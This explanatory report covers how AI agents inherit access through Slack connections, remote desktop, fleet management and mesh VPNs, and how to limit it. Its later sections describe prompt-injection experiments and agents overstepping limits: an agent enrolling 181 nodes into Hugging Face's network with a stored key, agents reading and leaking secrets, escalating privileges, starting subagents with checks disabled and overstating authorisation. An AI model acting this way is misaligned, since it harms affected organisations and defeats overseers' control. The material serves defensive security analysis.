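Claude never receives the keys, because a proxy adds them to its outgoing requests. But Anthropic's *Per-service connection guides* warns that whatever the connected account can reach is available to every member of the channels it covers. Administrators can restrict which types of request Claude sends, but to restrict which records come back, they have to limit what the account itself can access, for example by sharing only certain Google Drive folders with it.

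Security vendors describe the same basic model. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) contrasts it with Slack's own GitHub integration, which acts with each user's personal access. Tenable adds that for services such as Google Drive, Claude uses the credential of the administrator who connected them. Anthropic offers a sign-in option that works this way, but it tells administrators to connect a dedicated account. If an administrator connects a personal account instead, everyone in the channel can use that person's access through Claude.

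When Pluto Security tested how far this sharing goes, Claude would not show a user messages from a private Slack channel the user had not joined, even when Claude was a member. The extra access in those tests came from the connections attached to a channel, not from Claude's membership of Slack channels.

Since Tenable wrote in July, Anthropic has added a way for Claude to use the permissions of the person asking in a channel. When a task needs a member's own calendar or email, Claude asks for approval, works with that member's permissions and records the work under their name. It doesn't use those connections for other people's requests or for scheduled work. The channel's shared connections remain available, so the repository example still holds. In June, Anthropic said it planned an additional check so that Claude would act only if both the channel and the person asking had access.

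As with other shared accounts, actions can be hard to trace to the person who requested them. Connected services log Claude's service account, and Anthropic says there is no per-action log of every task and who asked for it. Pull requests link to the Slack conversation they came from, and Enterprise customers can retrieve session transcripts. Anthropic also exports a list of network requests, but the list can be incomplete, so a missing entry does not prove that Claude made no request. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that giving an agent its own identity identifies who acted without showing who authorised the action.

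Scheduled tasks, which Anthropic calls routines, keep using the channel's connections long after the original request. Pluto Security found that a single plain request from one member created a daily routine without approval. It also reports that routines keep running after their creator leaves the company, until someone removes the creator from the channel.

By default, anyone in a channel where Claude is present can give it tasks. Enterprise customers can restrict this by role, but every built-in role includes access to Claude Tag, so a member loses access only after an administrator gives them a custom role without it. A member in several groups keeps access if any of their roles allows it.

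## Remote desktop and remote management services

Automation platforms mostly work with services that accept requests from other software. Many older business programs don't, so people have to operate them through windows and menus. An agent can reach these programs through remote desktop software, which shows one computer's screen on another and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. Remote management software lets an administrator change many computers from one console, usually without viewing their screens.

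### What a remote session conveys

Suppose the developer also leaves a desktop PC signed in at the office. It runs the company's old stock-control program, which has no programming interface. When she opens a remote session from her laptop, she can use the PC's files and applications "as if you were sitting in front of it", as Microsoft's *Understanding security warnings when opening Remote Desktop (RDP) files* puts it.

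A user's stock program checked her password when she opened it. Since then it has accepted any keyboard and mouse input, so anyone controlling the session can change stock levels in her name. This ambient authority also extends to her email, her chat program and every website where her browser is signed in.

A session can also combine several people's rights. If a warehouse manager signed in to the stock program on that PC last week and never signed out, whoever controls the session has the manager's rights in that program and the developer's rights everywhere else. A review of the developer's accounts would miss the manager's access. It would also find no key or service account for the stock program, because the session needs neither.

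The controller can do only what the program's screens let that user do, and a program that requires a password again before a large write-off will still require it. Signing out also helps because it closes the open programs, whereas disconnecting from Windows Remote Desktop normally leaves them running for the next connection.

### Four kinds of remote access

Remote access products differ in which account the controller acts under and how many machines one sign-in covers. Some products offer more than one arrangement.

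| Kind | Account the controller acts under | Machines within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attended screen sharing | That of the person at the machine, who accepts the connection | One, until that person ends the session |
| Unattended remote access | That of whoever is signed in on the machine, or another whose password the controller has | Usually every machine saved under the same remote access login |
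| Windows Remote Desktop | The account used to sign in to the remote machine | Every reachable machine that admits that account |
| Fleet management software | Often the machine's own system account, which has full control of it | Every machine the administrator's role covers, possibly the whole company |

In attended sharing, a person can watch the screen and stop the session. Unattended access uses a program that runs constantly on the target machine and accepts connections when nobody is there. This lets a company have an agent work overnight, but without a person at the screen who might notice a mistake.

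Windows Remote Desktop normally lets in members of the Remote Desktop Users group, and each target machine has its own list of members. A deployer therefore has to check the targets as well as the developer's laptop to find out which machines the developer's account can open.

Companies use fleet management software, such as Microsoft's Intune, to manage staff laptops and phones. A program on each device carries out instructions from the central service, such as installing software, running a script or erasing the device. Vendors often call this program an "agent", though it involves no AI model. Managed service providers, which look after other companies' computers, use similar products called remote monitoring and management (RMM) software. An AI agent signed in to the management console of either kind of product may be able to affect thousands of machines without having a user account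 on any of them.

### How a connection joins two machines

A remote connection between a laptop and an office PC can give programs on either one access to the other, even if someone reviewing access treats them as separate machines, each with its own users and files.

An agent running as the developer may be able to use a saved connection on her laptop to open the office PC without seeing her password. This is because Windows can store what Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard* calls "Windows credentials", which it uses to connect to other computers on a network. However, if the laptop has Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, sign-ins that use Windows credentials saved by the Remote Desktop program fail. Two laptops with the same saved connections can therefore differ in which computers an agent can reach from them.

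What the session can reach beyond the PC depends on the connection mode. Microsoft's *Remote Credential Guard* compares three:

- In an ordinary Remote Desktop session, the PC receives and stores the developer's credentials, and the session can sign in to other systems as her.
- With Remote Credential Guard, her credentials stay on the laptop, but the session can still sign in elsewhere as her.
- In Restricted Admin mode, the session connects to other systems under the PC's own identity.

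Restricted Admin mode helps contain an agent by preventing it from using the developer's identity beyond the PC, but the account must belong to the PC's Administrators group. The company would be giving the agent full control of one machine to limit its reach across the network, and the PC's own identity may still have network rights.

Device sharing, which Microsoft calls redirection, gives the office PC access to resources on the developer's laptop. If she shares her laptop's drives with the session, the PC can read and write files on them, including files in network folders that appear on the laptop as drives. A shared clipboard lets the PC read anything she copies, such as a password. A shared smart card lets it sign in to other systems as her. Passkeys, which replace passwords on websites, can be shared too, though Windows then marks the sign-in prompt as coming from a remote session.

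Device sharing can undo a deliberate separation between an agent and a person's files. Suppose the company gives the coding agent its own PC so that it can't read the developer's files. To check the agent's work, she connects to that PC from her laptop, using the agent's account and sharing her drives. While she is connected, the agent may be able to read and change files on her laptop. Neither machine's user list would show this access, because sharing is a setting of the connection.

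Recent defaults are safer than older ones. In guidance last updated in 2021, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2011) warned that remote desktop programs shared the clipboard by default and that most also shared local devices. It advised turning off clipboard and drive sharing on the server. *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* (Su, 2025) announced that Microsoft's cloud desktop service would disable clipboard, drive, USB and printer sharing by default, but only for newly created groups of machines.

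In April 2026, Microsoft changed the default for RDP files, which store connection settings. Each kind of sharing that a file requests now stays off until the user selects it. The change doesn't affect connections made by typing the PC's name into Remote Desktop, so a deployer needs to know how people connect as well as which version of Windows they have. Where work depends on copying and pasting, Microsoft says administrators of Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365 can limit the clipboard to one direction and to certain types of data.

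### When an agent operates the screen

Some agents can operate a screen themselves, which developers call computer use. The model receives screenshots and replies with clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic added this ability in March 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code, and to Cowork, its agent for office tasks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026), Claude first tries its connections to services such as Slack and takes over the desktop only when no other interface is available. Claude therefore controls the screen less often, but does so in programs like the stock system, where a deployer has few other ways to limit the agent.

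Screen control is hard to check from outside the model. Another program can check a call to a refund tool because the call includes the amount and the account, but a click includes only a screen position, and its effect depends on what is displayed there. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* advises particular caution because Claude operates the screen "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

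Anthropic provides a coarser check. According to its *Put Claude to work on your computer*, Claude asks for permission before using each new application, and some applications are off-limits by default. But permission to use the stock program covers deleting a part as well as looking it up, if the signed-in account can do both. Permission to use a remote desktop program could cover far more, because every application on the other computer appears inside that program's window.

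Applications also affect one another. In an example from Anthropic, Claude clicks a link in an email program and the link opens in Chrome, which the user never allowed Claude to use. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

Prompt injection can also reach an agent through the screen, which may show email and web pages that strangers wrote. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist injected instructions and added a further layer of defence, but it still warns that Claude will sometimes follow instructions in a web page or image that conflict with the user's.

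Anthropic's *Computer use tool* mainly advises isolating the agent in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. It also advises against giving the model sensitive data, such as account login information, and against computer use in applications that hold health, financial or other personal records. For tasks that stay inside web pages, it suggests a separate browser tool that doesn't need a full desktop.

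A dedicated machine keeps the agent away from the developer's open email, browser sessions and saved connections, but the stock program still requires a login. A person could sign in beforehand, using a separate account with only the rights the task needs. The agent can then use that account without receiving its password, as with a stored connection.

The guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes no measurements of how often agents use remote sessions or management consoles beyond their task.

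### Official guidance on remote access software

CISA's warnings about remote management software predate these agents. In January 2023, CISA (2023), the National Security Agency (NSA) and a centre that shares security information among state and local governments described criminals who used legitimate RMM software to steal money from bank accounts. CISA's *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023) followed that August. Two later cases show how much can depend on management software an organisation already has.

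CISA's *Ransomware Actors Exploit Unpatched SimpleHelp Remote Monitoring and Management* (2025) reported that criminals had used outdated copies of SimpleHelp, a remote monitoring and management (RMM) product, to reach the customers of a company that supplies utility billing software. CISA told organisations to look for SimpleHelp both as a standalone installation and inside other vendors' products. A customer may therefore have remote access software that it never chose and that does not appear in its purchase records.

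The other was an attack on 11 March 2026 that affected the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a medical technology company. Stryker said it had no indication of ransomware or malware, according to the American Hospital Association's *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack*. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to tighten the settings of their fleet management software and warned of attacks that misuse such legitimate products.

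CISA's guidance since 2024 asks organisations to list:

- all their hardware, software and systems, with more frequent updates for critical ones, under CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025)
- the RMM software on their networks, with an analysis of its risks and of the vendors' security controls
- the identities, access and actions of their managed service providers, as NSA and CISA's *Mitigate Risks from MSPs in Cloud Environments* (2024) recommends
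- systems exposed to the internet, so that they can remove unnecessary exposure and secure the rest, as gHale (2026), in *Feds’ Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure*, reports

It also asks them to restrict several kinds of access:

- Every account, role and process should follow the principle of least privilege, and organisations should review access every quarter.
- Administrators should use separate accounts for ordinary work such as email.
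- Roles in fleet management software should limit both the actions an administrator can take and the users and devices those actions can affect.
- A second administrator should approve high-impact changes, including wiping devices and running scripts.
- Administrators should sign in with a method that resists phishing, such as a hardware security key.
- Organisations should not expose Remote Desktop to the internet, or should add other protections if they must.

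CISA describes its voluntary performance goals as a minimum. Their rule on privileges covers "processes" as well as user accounts, so it applies to an agent whichever account it runs under. CISA rates the rule as cheap and simple to implement. That seems optimistic for remote sessions, where the rights of whoever controls the session depend on which programs are open and who signed in to them.

The inventory goal doesn't mention saved connections or shared drives, so the developer's company could list the laptop, the office PC and the stock program correctly and still miss the link between them. Keeping Remote Desktop off the internet protects the PC from outsiders, but not from an agent on a laptop that is already inside the company's network or connects to it through a mesh VPN, a private network of enrolled devices.

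Separate administrator accounts help more directly. An agent running under an IT administrator's everyday account doesn't automatically gain the rights of the administrator's management console account. If the agent does have console access, a role limited to ten test laptops prevents it from erasing the rest of the fleet. Like approval gates in CI, a second administrator's approval can also stop a harmful change if the agent can't use the approver's account.

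## Mesh VPNs and access by device identity

The developer can connect to her office PC from her laptop at home because both computers belong to the company's mesh VPN, in which enrolled devices connect directly to one another. A central policy allows or refuses each connection based on the devices' identities. Her coding agent doesn't have to sign in to this network, because the laptop already has. The agent can use any connection the policy allows the laptop, as can any other program running on it, so this is another case of ambient authority.

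Tailscale makes a mesh VPN and says that virtually every AI company uses it. Tailscale calls a customer's private network a tailnet and each enrolled device a node.

### How a device joins

A person enrols a laptop by signing in through a web browser. That doesn't work for a server with nobody at the keyboard, so an administrator generates an enrolment key, which Tailscale calls an auth key, and gives it to the server. According to Tailscale's *Auth keys*, the administrator chooses whether the key works once or many times, when it expires (after at most 90 days) and which tags it assigns.

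If the company enrols a new CI machine this way, the machine generates a key pair, called a node key, and sends the auth key to Tailscale's coordination server. The server links the node key to an identity, which is the tags on the auth key or, if it has none, the user who generated it. The server then gives the machine's public key to other nodes, and the machine can make any connection the policy allows for that identity.

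Tailscale uses an auth key only to enrol a device, so the device stays on the network if the key later expires or an administrator revokes it. Users normally have to sign in again on their devices after 180 days, but Tailscale turns off this requirement for tagged devices by default. A tagged server enrolled with a one-day key can therefore remain connected for years.

Tailscale's *Group devices with tags* describes tags as "essentially service accounts". Tagging a device removes its link to an individual user, so the device stays on the network when that user leaves the company. A device with several tags gets the access that the policy gives to each of them.

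One tag can also own another. For example, a deployment tool's key might carry a "deployment" tag that owns both the production tag and the test tag, so the tool can assign either to a new server. Someone who lists only the tag on the key would miss the tool's access to production.

Tags don't restrict access until someone writes a policy that uses them. Tailscale's default policy, shown in *Grant examples*, allows all connections between devices in the tailnet. Larger policies are hard to check by reading them, and tools such as TailscaleHound map the access paths those policies create.

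### Machines that never enrolled

The company's printers and its cloud-hosted database can't run Tailscale's software. To make them available, an administrator can set up a subnet router, an enrolled device that passes traffic between the tailnet and an ordinary network. The agent on the laptop may then be able to reach machines that don't appear in the list of enrolled devices.

Tailscale's *Subnet routers* describes two settings that control this. An administrator approves the route, which tells other devices that the network is available through the router, and an access rule determines who may send traffic there. A rule can cover a range of addresses, so a database added to that range later becomes reachable without a policy change. An administrator can also have routes from certain users or tags approved automatically, in which case new routes skip review but the access rule still applies.

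By default, traffic that passes through the router appears to come from the router, so the database's own log doesn't show whether a connection came from the laptop or another device on the tailnet.

Cloudflare's mesh product works similarly. Cloudflare's *Routes* says that other devices can at first reach only the enrolled node, but once an administrator adds a route, they can reach any host on the network behind that node.

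### Reaching a service and being able to use it

An agent with network reach can open a connection to a service, but what it can do next depends on the service. The company's database requires a user name and password, so an agent without them can connect to the port but can't read any records. Instructions from the hosting company Railway for reaching a database through Tailscale still include the database password in the connection address.

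An agent needs both network access to the database and a password to get in. On the developer's laptop it probably has both, because the laptop is on the network and configuration files often contain passwords. The company could keep the agent out by removing either one.

Sometimes an agent can use a service simply because its machine is on the right network. The simplest case is a service with no login, such as an old printer or an internal dashboard whose owner assumed that only staff could connect. The agent can do anything on that service that a member of staff could.

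A service can also accept the device's network identity as a login. Tailscale SSH, which opens a command line on another machine, works this way, so the user doesn't need a separate password or SSH key. The policy must still allow both the network connection and the SSH session, according to Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock*. Tagged devices can use SSH only to reach other tagged devices, so a CI machine couldn't open a session on the developer's laptop.

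Some tools extend access by device identity to cloud services. *tsiam*, a third-party program, issues short-lived tokens on behalf of a Tailscale node. Software on that node can exchange the tokens for credentials to cloud databases and storage, so an agent running there could reach the company's cloud data without a stored cloud key.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI agent used an enrolment key to join the private network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent consisted of its own models, which it had been evaluating (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

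According to Tailscale (2026), the agent had access to a store of 136 keys at Hugging Face, one of which was a reusable auth key for enrolling CI machines. Over several days, the agent used that key to enrol 181 nodes, which ran outside Hugging Face's own systems. Each node received the CI tag and all the access that came with it. Tailscale says nobody found or exploited a vulnerability in its product. The key was valid, and the service enrolled the nodes as configured.

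The key directly permitted only one action, adding a machine to the network, but every machine it added could reach whatever a CI machine could reach. The first machine had all of that access, so the other 180 added no new destinations, though they did leave more machines to find and remove.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges, in five datasets. These findings cover the whole incident, so they don't show how much of the access came through Tailscale.

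They also describe what the agent did, which may be less than it could have done. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of an unauthorised package release doesn't prove that the agent lacked the access to make one.

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Revoking a Tailscale auth key prevents new enrolments, but an administrator has to delete existing nodes separately unless they were enrolled as "ephemeral". Tailscale removes ephemeral nodes automatically once they are inactive.

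### Measures that would have prevented the enrolments

Tailscale mainly recommends workload identity federation, in which a machine proves its identity through the platform it runs on instead of with a stored key. This method uses OpenID Connect, which CI jobs can also use to take on cloud roles.

Tailscale's *Workload identity federation* describes much the same exchange as for cloud roles, but Tailscale checks the platform's signed statement, and the administrator's rules determine which tags the machine receives. The machine then joins the network with a short-lived token.

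If Hugging Face had used this method and deleted the old key, the store would have held no Tailscale key to copy. Machines outside its CI system could not have obtained the signed statement for themselves. *OIDC workload identity on AWS* (2025), by the security firm Latacora, describes the same replacement of long-lived keys. It adds that a company can assign tags based on details the cloud platform has verified, such as the account and role a server runs under.

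As with cloud roles, a broad rule weakens this protection, and Tailscale lets administrators use wildcards in their rules. An agent working inside a qualifying CI job could also join the network legitimately, because the platform confirms the job's identity but doesn't check what the agent is doing. Tailscale describes the cloud identity as "ambient authority".

Requiring approval for new nodes could also have kept these machines off the network. With Tailscale's *Device approval* turned on, a new device can't send or receive traffic until an administrator approves it. However, an administrator can pre-approve an auth key, and devices that use it skip the review. Companies have good reason to do this for CI machines, which may start in the middle of the night and exist for only a few minutes.

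A company can automate the approval instead, for example by checking each new device against its own register. Tailnet Lock is stricter because it requires a trusted device to sign a new node's key before other nodes accept it. Tailscale suggests programming the signing device to check that CI nodes come from an expected range of addresses. That check should have rejected nodes running outside Hugging Face, unless the auth key had been signed in advance, because nodes that join with a pre-signed key skip the separate signing step.

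Either of two further measures would have kept the long-lived keys in the store of 136 from being read in bulk. A vault can hold the long-lived keys and issue only short-lived credentials based on them. A proxy can add credentials to requests as they pass through, as Anthropic's does for Claude Tag, although an agent with access to such a proxy can still send requests through it.

### Measures that would have limited or revealed them

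Tailscale revokes a single-use key after it enrols one node. If the key in the store had been single-use, the agent could have enrolled one node instead of 181, or none if the key had already been used. A node enrolled this way would still have had the full access of a CI machine.

A company that starts hundreds of CI machines a day needs a new single-use key for each one. It can create these keys automatically through an OAuth client, a credential with permission to generate keys, but it then has to protect that credential as carefully as the reusable key it replaced.

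How much a short expiry helps depends on whether the key expires before an agent finds it. If this key had already expired, the agent could not have used it to enrol any nodes. Expiry a day after the agent found it would have prevented only later enrolments, and the nodes enrolled on the first day would have remained.

Narrow tags would not have prevented any enrolments, but they would have reduced what each node could reach. If a CI machine only runs tests, its tag might allow connections only to a test database and a package store. Federation and approval would both admit a legitimate CI machine with an agent working inside it, but the tag would still limit what the agent could reach from there.

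Tags take some planning because Tailscale can't express a rule for devices that have both the "production" and "database" tags. An administrator has to create a combined "production database" tag instead, add another tag for each new combination, and keep the list up to date.

Flow logs could have revealed the new nodes' activity. According to Tailscale's *Network flow logs*, they record which nodes connected and how much data passed, but not its contents. Both ends of a connection report it, so Hugging Face's own servers would have logged connections from the new nodes. To stop an intrusion in progress, a company has to send the logs to a monitoring system and write rules that raise an alert. Otherwise, the logs mainly help investigators afterwards, and a company has to export them to keep them longer than Tailscale's 30 days.

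### Why customers had not adopted them

Federation was still new at the time of the incident. Before its beta release in autumn 2025, CI machines could join a tailnet only with static credentials, as Tailscale acknowledged when it introduced the feature. Tailscale's *Workload identity federation is generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 19 February, about five months before the incident. The feature is available on every plan, so price doesn't explain the low uptake.

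Tailscale's earlier advice also favoured stored keys. Its guide to managing servers (Tailscale, 2022) recommended a tagged auth key, a reusable one for anyone enrolling several servers, and a pre-authorised one for companies that wanted device approval only for staff devices. A company that followed this advice would have had a working system and little reason to change it. Switching also takes some effort. A company with several Amazon cloud accounts, for instance, has to configure a separate federated identity for each.

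Several of the other measures are off by default, and some cost more:

- Device approval is available on every plan, but an administrator has to turn it on.
- Tailnet Lock is off by default and available only on the Personal and Enterprise plans.
- Flow logs are off by default and available only on the Premium and Enterprise plans.

Tailscale says that vaults that issue short-lived credentials take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that "when security requires work, people don't do it." Most of its customers haven't looked at proxies that add credentials because they are so new.

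Tailscale is assessing its own product here, and it sells some of the remedies. It claims that one such proxy would have protected the 136 keys, but it had bought the proxy's maker a few months earlier. It does accept blame for not making the safer settings obvious, and it promises better documentation, more prompts and safer defaults. It gives no figures for how many customers use federation or still rely on reusable keys.

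### How NetBird's defaults compare

NetBird is another mesh VPN. Its enrolment keys are called setup keys, and its groups work much like Tailscale's tags.

| | Tailscale | NetBird |
|---|---|---|
| Access in a new network | Every device can connect to every other | Every device can connect to every other |
| Lifetime of an enrolment key | 90 days unless the administrator chooses fewer | 7 days already filled in, but a blank field means it never expires |
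| Enrolled devices after the key expires or is revoked | Stay connected | Stay connected |

By default, a reusable NetBird setup key can enrol any number of machines. *Automate Deployments and Onboard Machines at Scale with Setup Keys*, from NetBird, recommends setting a limit, such as 30 for a company enrolling 30 machines. When an administrator creates a key while adding a single machine, the key by default works once, expires in 24 hours and assigns no groups.

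Even a machine enrolled with that key can reach every other device at first, because NetBird's default policy applies to all devices regardless of group. NetBird's *Understanding Groups and Access Policies* explains that the product originally blocked all connections until an administrator wrote a policy, and early users thought it was broken. NetBird added the permissive default to help them get started, and now advises removing it before production use.

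Stricter policies have no effect while the default policy remains, because it still allows everything. NetBird tells administrators to prepare replacement policies before they delete the default, because otherwise all communication between devices will stop. Unless the administrator specifies ports in a policy, either side can start a connection, so a rule meant to let laptops reach servers also lets an agent on a server reach the laptops.

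## How agents behave when they hold more access than a task needs

The developer's coding agent can start CI jobs, use stored connections, open her office PC and reach machines on the company's private network. Whether it uses this access when the task doesn't require it depends on the model and on what the model reads while working. Most experiments attack the agent, so they measure how easily an outsider can get it to misuse its access. Much of the evidence about agents that go beyond their task without an attacker comes from the companies that make them.

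### Real tools under attack

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested four models in GrantBox, a sandbox that connects agents to working services. Earlier tests mostly used simplified tools written for the purpose, with no cloud account or production database behind them. GrantBox has ten MCP servers, each covering one service, with 122 tools in all:

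- Three servers manage cloud infrastructure, and two of these are for Alibaba's cloud.
- Three handle personal data, including email and Notion notes.
- Two work on local files and code repositories.
- Two look things up in Wikipedia and an archive of research papers.

A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests for these tools. For each one, GrantBox picked two to five servers at random, and the model checked that a realistic task could use them together. The requests needed an average of 5.67 tools across 3.15 servers. Each server has about 12 tools, so an agent given every tool on three servers would have about 36 for a task that needs fewer than six.

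The model also wrote 50 malicious requests, each using at most two servers, and reworded them to sound natural in context. Of these, 36% were meant to extract data, 24% to disrupt infrastructure and 16% to corrupt task lists or other parts of the user's workspace. The rest were meant to destroy data or exhaust resources.

Zhang and colleagues paired each ordinary request with five malicious ones chosen at random. They tested each pair in a separate run, delivering the malicious request through prompt injection. This made 500 runs for each combination of model and agent design.

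The study compared two common agent designs. A ReAct (reasoning and acting) agent chooses one step at a time, using the results of earlier steps. A plan-and-execute agent writes a complete plan first and then works through it. Suppose a user wants a server's error log summarised and emailed to her, and the log contains planted text. The ReAct agent chooses its next action after reading that text, whereas the plan-and-execute agent planned to write and send the summary before reading it.

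| Model | Attacks that succeeded, ReAct | Attacks that succeeded, plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash a lot, Qwen3-Max somewhat and DeepSeek-V3 not at all. Of the four models, DeepSeek-V3 resisted manipulation best as a ReAct agent and worst with a plan. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models follow complex instructions more closely, which makes them easier to manipulate but also better at keeping to a plan. Four models are too few to test that explanation. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a fixed plan may leave an agent less able to handle unexpected situations.

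Corrupting the user's workspace was the most successful kind of attack in five of the eight combinations, probably because each step looks fairly harmless. The models were more likely to notice requests that would cause irreversible damage and ask for confirmation, especially with a plan. Even so, 68% of the attempts to disrupt infrastructure succeeded against GPT-5 with a plan.

The paper doesn't define a successful attack. GrantBox records which tools each malicious request should need, so success might mean that the agent called those tools or that the intended damage occurred. A call that the service rejected would count under the first definition but not the second. The success rates are useful for comparing models and designs, but they don't show how much damage the agents did.

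The experiment also didn't show whether agents overreach unprompted, because every run contained an attack. It tested only the models' own caution, with no added defences, and didn't compare agents that had many tools with agents that had few.

Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the tests and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the most resistant model from another developer and in 24% to 53% against most of the others.

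But Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker and trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. This attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 13% when Anthropic added a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. In the runs without the filter, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from that model's responses. A deployer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to prompt injection could therefore have another model handling some requests.

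### Microsoft's small experiment

Goel's analysis, from May 2026, covers both attacks and unprompted overreach. He sorts the risks into six overlapping categories:

- **Capability–intent mismatch:** the agent has tools that go beyond its purpose.
- **Ambient authority leakage:** the agent's tools use credentials or network access that happen to be in its environment.
- **Indirect secret exposure:** a password or key escapes through a log, an error message or a changed file.
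- **State persistence:** a change the agent makes keeps affecting later work.
- **Prompt injection:** planted text overrides the agent's instructions.
- **Composition:** several steps, each harmless alone, combine to do damage.

He tested four of these with a ReAct agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. He ran each scenario ten times without protection and ten times with a protection chosen for that scenario, 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of the task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily or by reading a secret.

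| Scenario | Protection | Unsafe runs, before and after | Completed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs only file tools | A shorter list of allowed tools | 4, then 0 | 7, then 6 |
| Repository files contain planted instructions | A content filter | 9, then 5 | 10, then 10 |
| The environment contains secrets | Removing the secrets | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check | 10, then 0 | 10, then 10 |

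The first scenario appears to be the only one without hostile material, so it is the only evidence here of an agent overreaching without an attacker. It is also the mildest case, since no secrets leaked.

Two of the protections removed access, so their perfect scores are unsurprising. The content filter left the access in place and screened for hostile text. Five of ten runs were still unsafe, down from nine of ten without it, and with so few runs that drop could be chance. The policy check also depended on recognising a bad script. It caught all ten, but with only ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as one in four.

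The protections also differed in their effect on running time. Removing secrets from the environment added 23 seconds, while the content filter added nearly 54 minutes because of retries around the blocked text. The policy check saved about three and a half minutes because the agent spent less time exploring. The shorter tool list may have prevented the agent from completing one task.

Goel says these rates apply only to his setup and don't estimate how common the problems are. He designed the scenarios to bring out the risks, and real work often needs broader access than his tasks did.

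### Overreach without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar in November 2026, reports a case that could easily happen on the developer's laptop. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file. It then read all of the PC's environment variables and leaked working passwords. According to the article, the assistant also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leaked credentials included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

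The assistant needed no special rights for this, and the missing file only prompted it to look. Removing secrets from the environment, as Goel did, would have left no secrets there for it to find.

TechRadar's tags for the article name the network security company NordLayer and its product NordLayer AI Scout, which suggests that the case came from a vendor with a commercial interest in publicising a dramatic example. The behaviour is plausible, but one case from such a source can't show how common it is.

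Anthropic looks for similar behaviour by monitoring most of its internal use of new models, in both real work and tests. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes the model trying, sometimes successfully, to get around a restriction on which websites it could visit during tests. Early versions of the model also occasionally sought more access to files. One tried to guess the computer's administrator password, and another arranged for a test program to run a command with full administrator rights.

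In those two cases, the early versions of Opus 4.8 attempted privilege escalation, whereas the coding assistant used access it already had. Narrowing an account's permissions directly limits the misuse of existing access, but preventing escalation also depends on whether the machine enforces those permissions properly.

Anthropic found a few cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. If the developer's agent could do this, a rule requiring her approval for certain actions might not apply to the agents it started. During testing outside Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 also used a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its own environment. Anthropic rated this incident as low in severity.

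The most serious cases occurred in hacking tests where the extra access was an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately turned on internet access. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but some of its actions affected real people and organisations.

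In all these tests, the models had a hacking task and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face incident were also under evaluation at the time. These cases show what capable agents can do with a network connection, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave during an ordinary task such as fixing a failing test.

### How often it happens

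Any one of these cases shows that a behaviour is possible. Working out how often it happens also requires counting the occasions on which it could have happened, and the published rates are based on counts of very different things.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tried to get around the website restriction in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. It gives the same upper limit for Mythos 5.1's workarounds. Neither figure measures how often an agent finds and uses a credential meant for another purpose, which is the main worry on the developer's laptop.

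A rate per response can also make a behaviour look rarer than it is for users, because an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one response out of 20,000, or 0.005%. If a task takes 200 responses and the cases are spread evenly, about one task in 100 will include it. A company running thousands of tasks a week would then see it regularly.

In the AISI test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). That is at least 2,000 times the rate from Anthropic's monitoring, but the two rates are barely comparable because AISI counted whole runs of a hacking exercise, while Anthropic counted single responses, many of them from ordinary work.

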